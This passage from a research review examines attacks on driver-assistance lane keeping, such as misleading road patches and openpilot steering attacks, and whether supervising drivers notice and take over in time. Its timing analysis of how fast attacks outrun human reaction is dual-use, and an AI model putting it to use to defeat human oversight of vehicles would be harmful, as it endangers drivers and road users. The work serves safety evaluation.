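This could help researchers tell whether people are responding to a patch or to the car's drift. Suppose the car starts to drift after three seconds and the hazard jumps soon afterwards. If the hazard doesn't jump in a version of the clip where the car stays in its lane, the drift probably prompted many of the responses. Researchers can see this in the pattern across a large group, but not from a single key press. They also need the same curve for the comparison clip, because some people will press the key during those six seconds even on an unaltered road.

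Ten people per attack are far too few for a real study. According to Panis and colleagues, estimating a smooth hazard curve for one person in one condition takes at least 1,000 trials, so they divide time into short intervals, which requires less data. *What can a hazard function teach us about drivers’ perception of hazards?* (2019) found that its results also depended on the type of curve fitted and on how the analysis treated people who never responded.

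Censoring works only if the reason for the missing time is unrelated to what the person would have done. If a video freezes after two seconds, researchers can keep those two seconds and treat the rest as censored. They can't do the same with someone excluded for guessing the study's purpose, because that person may have guessed it by noticing the attack.

### What to report

Most of these calculations are easy if researchers publish one row of data for every trial, with names removed. At a minimum, a report should state:

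- how many people the researchers recruited, excluded (and why) and analyzed
- the number of trials and responses for each attack clip and each comparison clip
- when the response window opened and closed, and which part of the comparison clip they counted
- d' and c, with any correction for rates of 0% or 100%
- confidence intervals that allow for several trials from the same person
- the largest difference they considered negligible, chosen beforehand, if they claim that people couldn't tell the clips apart
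- the time of every key press, and how they treated trials without one

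## From a key press to taking over in time

Even a carefully calculated missed-detection rate shows only how often people failed to press a key. To avoid a crash, a supervising driver has to turn the wheel or press a pedal early enough for the car to respond.

### Working out the time budget

The time budget runs from the first moment a driver could see the attack to the last moment when taking over would still prevent harm. Suppose Ana, the hypothetical driver from earlier, approaches another stained patch. The stains become visible at 0 seconds. The car will begin to drift at 2.5 seconds and leave its lane at 3.3 seconds. Once Ana turns the wheel, the car needs 0.4 seconds to respond, so she has a time budget of 2.9 seconds to start steering.

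| Event | If Ana distrusts the patch | If Ana thinks it is a repair |
|---|---|---|
| The stains become visible | 0.0 seconds | 0.0 seconds |
| She realizes something is wrong | 1.3 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| She decides to take over | 1.7 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| She starts to steer | 2.2 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| The car responds | 2.6 seconds | 3.9 seconds |

In the right-hand column, Ana watches the road the whole time and starts steering one second after the car begins to drift. She is still too late, because only 0.4 seconds of her time budget were left when the drift began.

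A clip test can count responses that would be too late on the road. If the response window stays open until the car leaves its lane at 3.3 seconds, a press at 3.1 seconds counts as a detection, although a driver would have to steer by 2.9 seconds to stay in the lane. People may also need longer to steer than to press a key. If steering takes 0.3 seconds longer, only people who press by 2.6 seconds would take over in time. Researchers who keep the time of every press can recalculate the missed-detection rate with this earlier deadline, but they need to measure the extra steering time with people at a steering wheel.

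*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar timeline but starts it when the attack takes effect. In Ana's case, that would leave 0.8 seconds before the car left its lane. This starting point suits attacks that leave the road unchanged, but for a visible patch it leaves out any time the driver had beforehand to become suspicious.

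### Where the 2.5 seconds come from

Attack papers often compare the available time with a driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds. In their workshop paper, Sato and colleagues divide this into 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 seconds to react physically, citing California's handbook for commercial drivers.

The California Highway Patrol hosts a copy of the handbook's 2019–2021 edition, a study guide for people who want to drive trucks and buses. The figures come from a passage on stopping distances, which states that an alert driver takes an average of 1¾ seconds to recognize a hazard after seeing it, then ¾ to 1 second to hit the brakes. The total is 2.5 to 2.75 seconds, and the attack papers use the lower end. At 55 mph, a vehicle travels 203 feet in that time and another 216 feet while braking.

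The passage cites no study. Georgia Department of Driver Services' *2.6 Controlling Speed* gives the same figures in almost the same words, so the two states probably used a shared text. A rough and fairly cautious number is sensible for teaching truck drivers to leave enough room, but less suitable as a threshold for deciding whether an attack succeeds. The handbook describes a person who is already driving and has to brake, whereas a supervising driver may have to steer, and their hands may be on the wheel or in their lap.

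Sato and colleagues argue that drivers would have too little time to respond to their road patch, even if its strange look made them more alert and therefore faster. The car leaves its lane about one second after the attack takes effect, and the physical reaction would take 0.75 seconds of that. This would leave the driver 0.25 seconds to perceive the problem, compared with the usual 1.75.

This is convincing if the driver first suspects a problem when the car drifts. By the same figures, a driver who already distrusts the patch could act 0.75 seconds after the drift begins, but the car would then have only 0.25 seconds to respond.

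The designers of openpilot allowed drivers much less than 2.5 seconds to react. According to Zhou and colleagues' 2022 paper, one of the software's safety principles is a one-second delay before a wrong steering command can take the car significantly off its path, for example across a lane line. That delay is too short if the average driver needs close to 2.5 seconds.

### How long people take to take over

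*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined take-over time as the time from a warning or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies' 520 averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. For partial automation, the mean was 2.14 seconds.

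The 2.5-second assumption is therefore reasonable as a rough average, but no single number describes drivers well, because they tend to take longer when they have more time. The slowest average came from a study that gave people a 60-second countdown. An earlier review cited in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis found the same pattern over much shorter periods.

| Time available | Average take-over time |
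|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds |

Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seating position before they act. The average response time from an experiment that gave people seven seconds will therefore overstate how long they need in an emergency.

But the short averages are too low. In an experiment with a three-second limit, nobody can record a take-over time of four seconds, because the car will already have crashed. According to the meta-analysis, the averages also left out people who never reacted, which lowers them further, just as it does in clip tests.

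Some of the studies compared conditions directly, which gives better evidence about what makes drivers faster or slower.

| Condition | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Doing a visual task without holding a device | 0.29 seconds slower |
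| Being able to anticipate the request to take over | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Receiving a request to take over | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |

The results for traffic and for anticipation each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of practice matters most for attack research, because a driver on the road would almost certainly be experiencing the attack for the first time. Most of the 129 studies tested each person in several conditions, so many of their averages include people who had already practiced.

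The meta-analysis also excluded studies that required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. Its averages describe drivers with their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals. Drivers whose cars require hands on the wheel could take over faster.

An average take-over time is also a poor guide to how many drivers would take over in time. If the time budget equals the average, somewhat more than half of the drivers will be in time, because a few very slow ones pull the average up. That share rises gradually as the budget grows, but the attack papers usually apply a single threshold and count the driver as too late if the car leaves its lane in less than 2.5 seconds. The choice of threshold hardly matters for an attack that takes one second, because very few of the 520 averages were that short. It determines the result for an attack that takes two seconds, which the 2.5-second threshold counts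 as too fast for the driver even though many of the drivers in the meta-analysis would have acted by then.

### When the car gives no warning

In most take-over experiments, drivers receive a take-over request when they need to act. Only 34 of the 520 averages in the meta-analysis come from conditions without one. Their mean was 2.40 seconds, compared with 2.75 seconds for the rest, so drivers may seem faster without a request.

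This comparison is misleading. When researchers tested the same situation with and without a request, drivers reacted 0.58 seconds faster on average with the request. The studies with requests were mostly about Level 3 automation, where drivers tended to have more time and were more often doing something else. Both averages also leave out drivers who never reacted, and there are probably more of them when the system fails silently.

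A car's other safety systems might warn the driver of an attack. Sato and colleagues tested this with openpilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry, which they drove at about 28 mph toward cardboard boxes just outside the lane. They fed the effect of their attack directly into the software instead of altering the road. The car hit the boxes in all 10 attack trials and in none of the 10 normal ones.

The lane-departure warning never sounded, because it relied on the same misled lane detection as the steering. The car's automatic emergency brakes did not activate either. Its forward-collision warning sounded in five of the 10 trials, on average 0.46 seconds before the impact, when the car was less than 6 meters from the boxes. Even the fastest group in the meta-analysis took longer, at 0.69 seconds. The trials show that a driver may have to notice the attack without useful help from the car, but they did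 not measure whether a driver would notice it.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines how people cope with silent failures. It describes two earlier experiments. In one, when a car's lane keeping failed silently, drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and left the lane more often. In the other, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when they were driving themselves.

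Their own experiment put 48 experienced drivers, aged 23 to 42, in a moving simulator. Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to deal with, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light or stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The hazard, or a clue that one might be hidden, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds.

Three-quarters of the drivers also had a display projected onto the view ahead. One version drew boxes around everything the car had detected, another showed its planned path, and a third showed both. During a failure, a pedestrian might have no box, or the planned path might run through them. No alarm sounded, so the driver had to spot the mismatch.

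Wang and colleagues list 186 successful take-overs and 32 failures to take over. On these figures, drivers missed about 15% of the silent failures. But 48 drivers with six events each should have produced 288 results, 70 more than this count includes. Depending on how many of those 70 the drivers missed, the true rate could be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

On average, drivers took over just 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. They acted about a second earlier when the hazard was visible than when it was hidden, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than during the day. They were also more likely to miss hidden hazards and hazards at night.

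A take-over could count as "successful" even if the driver would have crashed. The simulator paused as soon as someone pressed the brake pedal past 10% of its travel or turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees, so nobody had to complete the maneuver. If the car was traveling at 50 km/h, it would have been about 15 meters from the hazard with 1.1 seconds left before reaching it. Stopping from that speed takes about 12 meters of hard braking, plus the distance the car travels before the brakes reach full force. Some of the 186 drivers might therefore have crashed anyway.

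The displays probably helped, but the evidence is indirect. Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness of the situation about 0.6 points higher than drivers with no display (the average rating was 5.2, and the highest was 7). People with higher ratings were more likely to take over in time. In the statistical model, all three displays improved takeover success by raising awareness, but in the direct comparison, success did not differ significantly between the displays.

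Drivers also gave these ratings after each event, when they knew whether they had taken over. Someone who had just stopped for a pedestrian might rate their awareness highly because they had stopped, so success could have raised the ratings, rather than awareness leading to success. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

The 15% is probably too low for a silent failure on the road, because all of the drivers had practiced on one failure beforehand and then met six more in a single drive. The hazards were also ones any driver would want to avoid. A road patch that looks like a repair gives drivers less reason to act, even if a display shows the car's path bending toward the next lane.

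### Simulations with a modeled driver

Some researchers have simulated the driver with a few rules. In Zhou and colleagues' 2022 study, the simulated driver detected anything abnormal within a hundredth of a second and acted 2.5 seconds later. The attacks changed the commands sent to the steering, accelerator and brakes, not the road or the camera picture, so they were not perception attacks. But they show how long a driver might have to respond once a car starts to malfunction.

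When the attack affected only the steering, or the steering and the accelerator together, the car reached a dangerous state after an average of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. The modeled driver prevented none of these events because, by assumption, it always waits 2.5 seconds before acting. A driver who needed only one second might have prevented some of them.

Unwanted acceleration took longer to become dangerous, an average of 3.3 seconds in one version of the attack. Here, the modeled driver prevented the original danger in 200 of 240 simulations, but the driver's response created a new danger in 160, for example by leaving the car stopped in the middle of a lane.

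In another version, the acceleration stayed within limits that the modeled driver treated as normal. The situation became dangerous after an average of 5 seconds, twice the driver's reaction time, yet the driver prevented only one dangerous event. The model's rules defined the change as unnoticeable, so the driver almost never responded. A real driver may or may not have noticed the car closing in on the one ahead.

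In their 2025 study of openpilot, Chen and colleagues found that every attack on the steering ended in an accident without any intervention. They then added a modeled driver, varied its reaction time, and ran 120 simulations of the steering attack for each reaction time.

| Driver's reaction time | Steering accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| 1.0 second | 77.5% |
| 1.5 seconds | 55.8% |
| 2.0 seconds | 58.1% |
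| 2.5 seconds | 48.3% |
| 3.0 seconds | 52.5% |
| 3.5 seconds | 40.0% |

Drivers who reacted faster clearly did better overall, but the small rises at 2 and 3 seconds are probably due to chance. With 120 simulations, each percentage has a margin of error of about 9 points. The true margin may be larger, because the simulations were repeats of only 12 different set-ups. The biggest change was between 1 and 1.5 seconds, which suggests that small differences in alertness matter most when a driver already reacts quickly.

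A driver who took 3.5 seconds still prevented 40% of the accidents, which is odd because the 2.5-second driver in the 2022 study prevented none. One reason may be that the slower driver could also brake. The car often sped toward the vehicle ahead during a steering attack, and automatic emergency braking alone prevented about 41% of the accidents by stopping the car before it left its lane. A driver who braked for the vehicle ahead could have had the same effect.

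Another possible reason is that the modeled driver was sometimes already correcting an ordinary wobble when the attack began. The driver steers back when the car comes within half a meter of a lane line, and Openpilot came that close in four of the six driving scenarios even without an attack.

The study also shows that a car's other safety systems can interfere with a take-over. When attacks targeted both steering and following distance, a driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding openpilot's safety checks and automatic emergency braking lowered this to 50% to 52%, because the emergency braking had priority and could override the driver. Ice can also leave the driver too little time. A driver and other safety functions together prevented 47% of simulated steering accidents on a dry road, but only 18% when the road had a quarter of its normal grip.

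Both simulations assume when the driver notices a problem. A clip test measures noticing but not the take-over. Researchers could combine the two by giving the modeled drivers the response times from a clip test and having the same share of them never respond.

### Seeing the hazard, taking over and avoiding the crash

Someone who notices a hazard in a clip test might not act on it in a car. In the Volvo test-track study, 21 drivers crashed while looking at an obstacle, and many of them would probably have pressed a key when it appeared in a clip.

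Taking over and avoiding a crash are also separate steps. *Coming Back into the Loop* (Louw, Markkula and colleagues, 2017) tested 75 drivers in a moving simulator. While the car drove itself along a motorway, gray fog hid the road from some drivers, and others did a distracting task. After 100 seconds, the fog or task ended and a yellow symbol appeared, meaning that drivers should watch the road and decide whether they needed to intervene. In two of the six events, the car ahead braked hard three seconds later.

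Drivers who had seen less of the road took longer to switch off the automation, but they did not start to avoid the car ahead any later. Starting to avoid the car late predicted a crash, but a slow take-over did not. In the events that ended in a crash, drivers began to avoid the car ahead when they were less than about 3.3 seconds from hitting it at their current closing speed.

Drivers could switch off the automation with a button on the steering wheel, but pressing it did nothing to avoid the car ahead. Pressing a space bar in a clip test is even less like avoiding a car. These drivers had received an alert, so their times do not apply to silent failures. But the result suggests that researchers should measure both when the driver first touches the controls and when the driver starts the right maneuver.

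The quality of the maneuver matters too. Zhang and colleagues note in their meta-analysis that, in several studies, drivers who had little time took over quickly but dangerously, braking or steering hard. A driver who jerks the wheel away from a false lane line could leave the lane on the other side.

### How far video results carry over to the road

Video leaves out the feel of the car drifting and the wheel turning, which could help a driver. It also leaves out the real danger that may make people act faster. The meta-analysis makes this point about simulators, where drivers may see little risk and so have less reason to hurry.

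Other omissions, such as tiredness and distraction, make people look better than they would be on the road. *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control* (Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue, 2025) summarizes research showing that automation lowers drivers' awareness of their surroundings and makes them drowsier and more distracted. After months of uneventful driving, a person may also come to believe that the car can handle almost anything.

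The balance between these errors depends largely on how quickly the attack works. Suppose 100 drivers approach a misleading patch and 80 fail to notice it, as a clip test might find. Of the 20 who notice, 12 take over at once and eight wait. The eight who wait and the 80 who didn't notice can then stay in their lane only by correcting the drift. If the car leaves its lane in less than a second, perhaps four of these 88 manage it, so 16 of the 100 drivers stay in their lane. If the drift takes five seconds, perhaps 66 manage it, so 78 stay in their lane, although the missed-detection rate is 80% in both cases.

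For a fast attack, it therefore matters little that a clip doesn't let drivers feel the car move, because a driver who starts to react when the car drifts will usually be too late. A clip test of how the road looks is fairly relevant here, though it probably overstates how many drivers would notice, unless the video is too blurred to show the attack properly. For a slow attack, most drivers may rely on the car's movement, so the same test could greatly exaggerate the danger. But feeling the drift doesn't guarantee a response, since some of the Volvo drivers did nothing when their car drifted.

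Evidence from real cars is also scarce in the take-over research. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used one. Take-over times did not differ significantly by type of simulator, averaging 2.67 seconds for desktop simulators, 2.84 for more realistic ones, and 2.57 for the most realistic group. This is mildly reassuring about desktop simulators, but the most realistic group combined 40 studies in moving simulators with the five in real cars, so the comparison can't show whether people respond the same way on the road.

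Zhang and colleagues conclude that take-over times from simulators may not match those on the road, but that the direction of an effect may still be right. If holding a phone slows take-over in a simulator, it probably does so in a car. The same is likely true of clip tests. If people miss a stained patch much more often than a pattern on the back of a truck under the same conditions, drivers would probably miss the patch more often too. The finding that 80% of participants missed an attack is much weaker evidence that 80% of drivers would miss it, and weaker still that 80% would crash.
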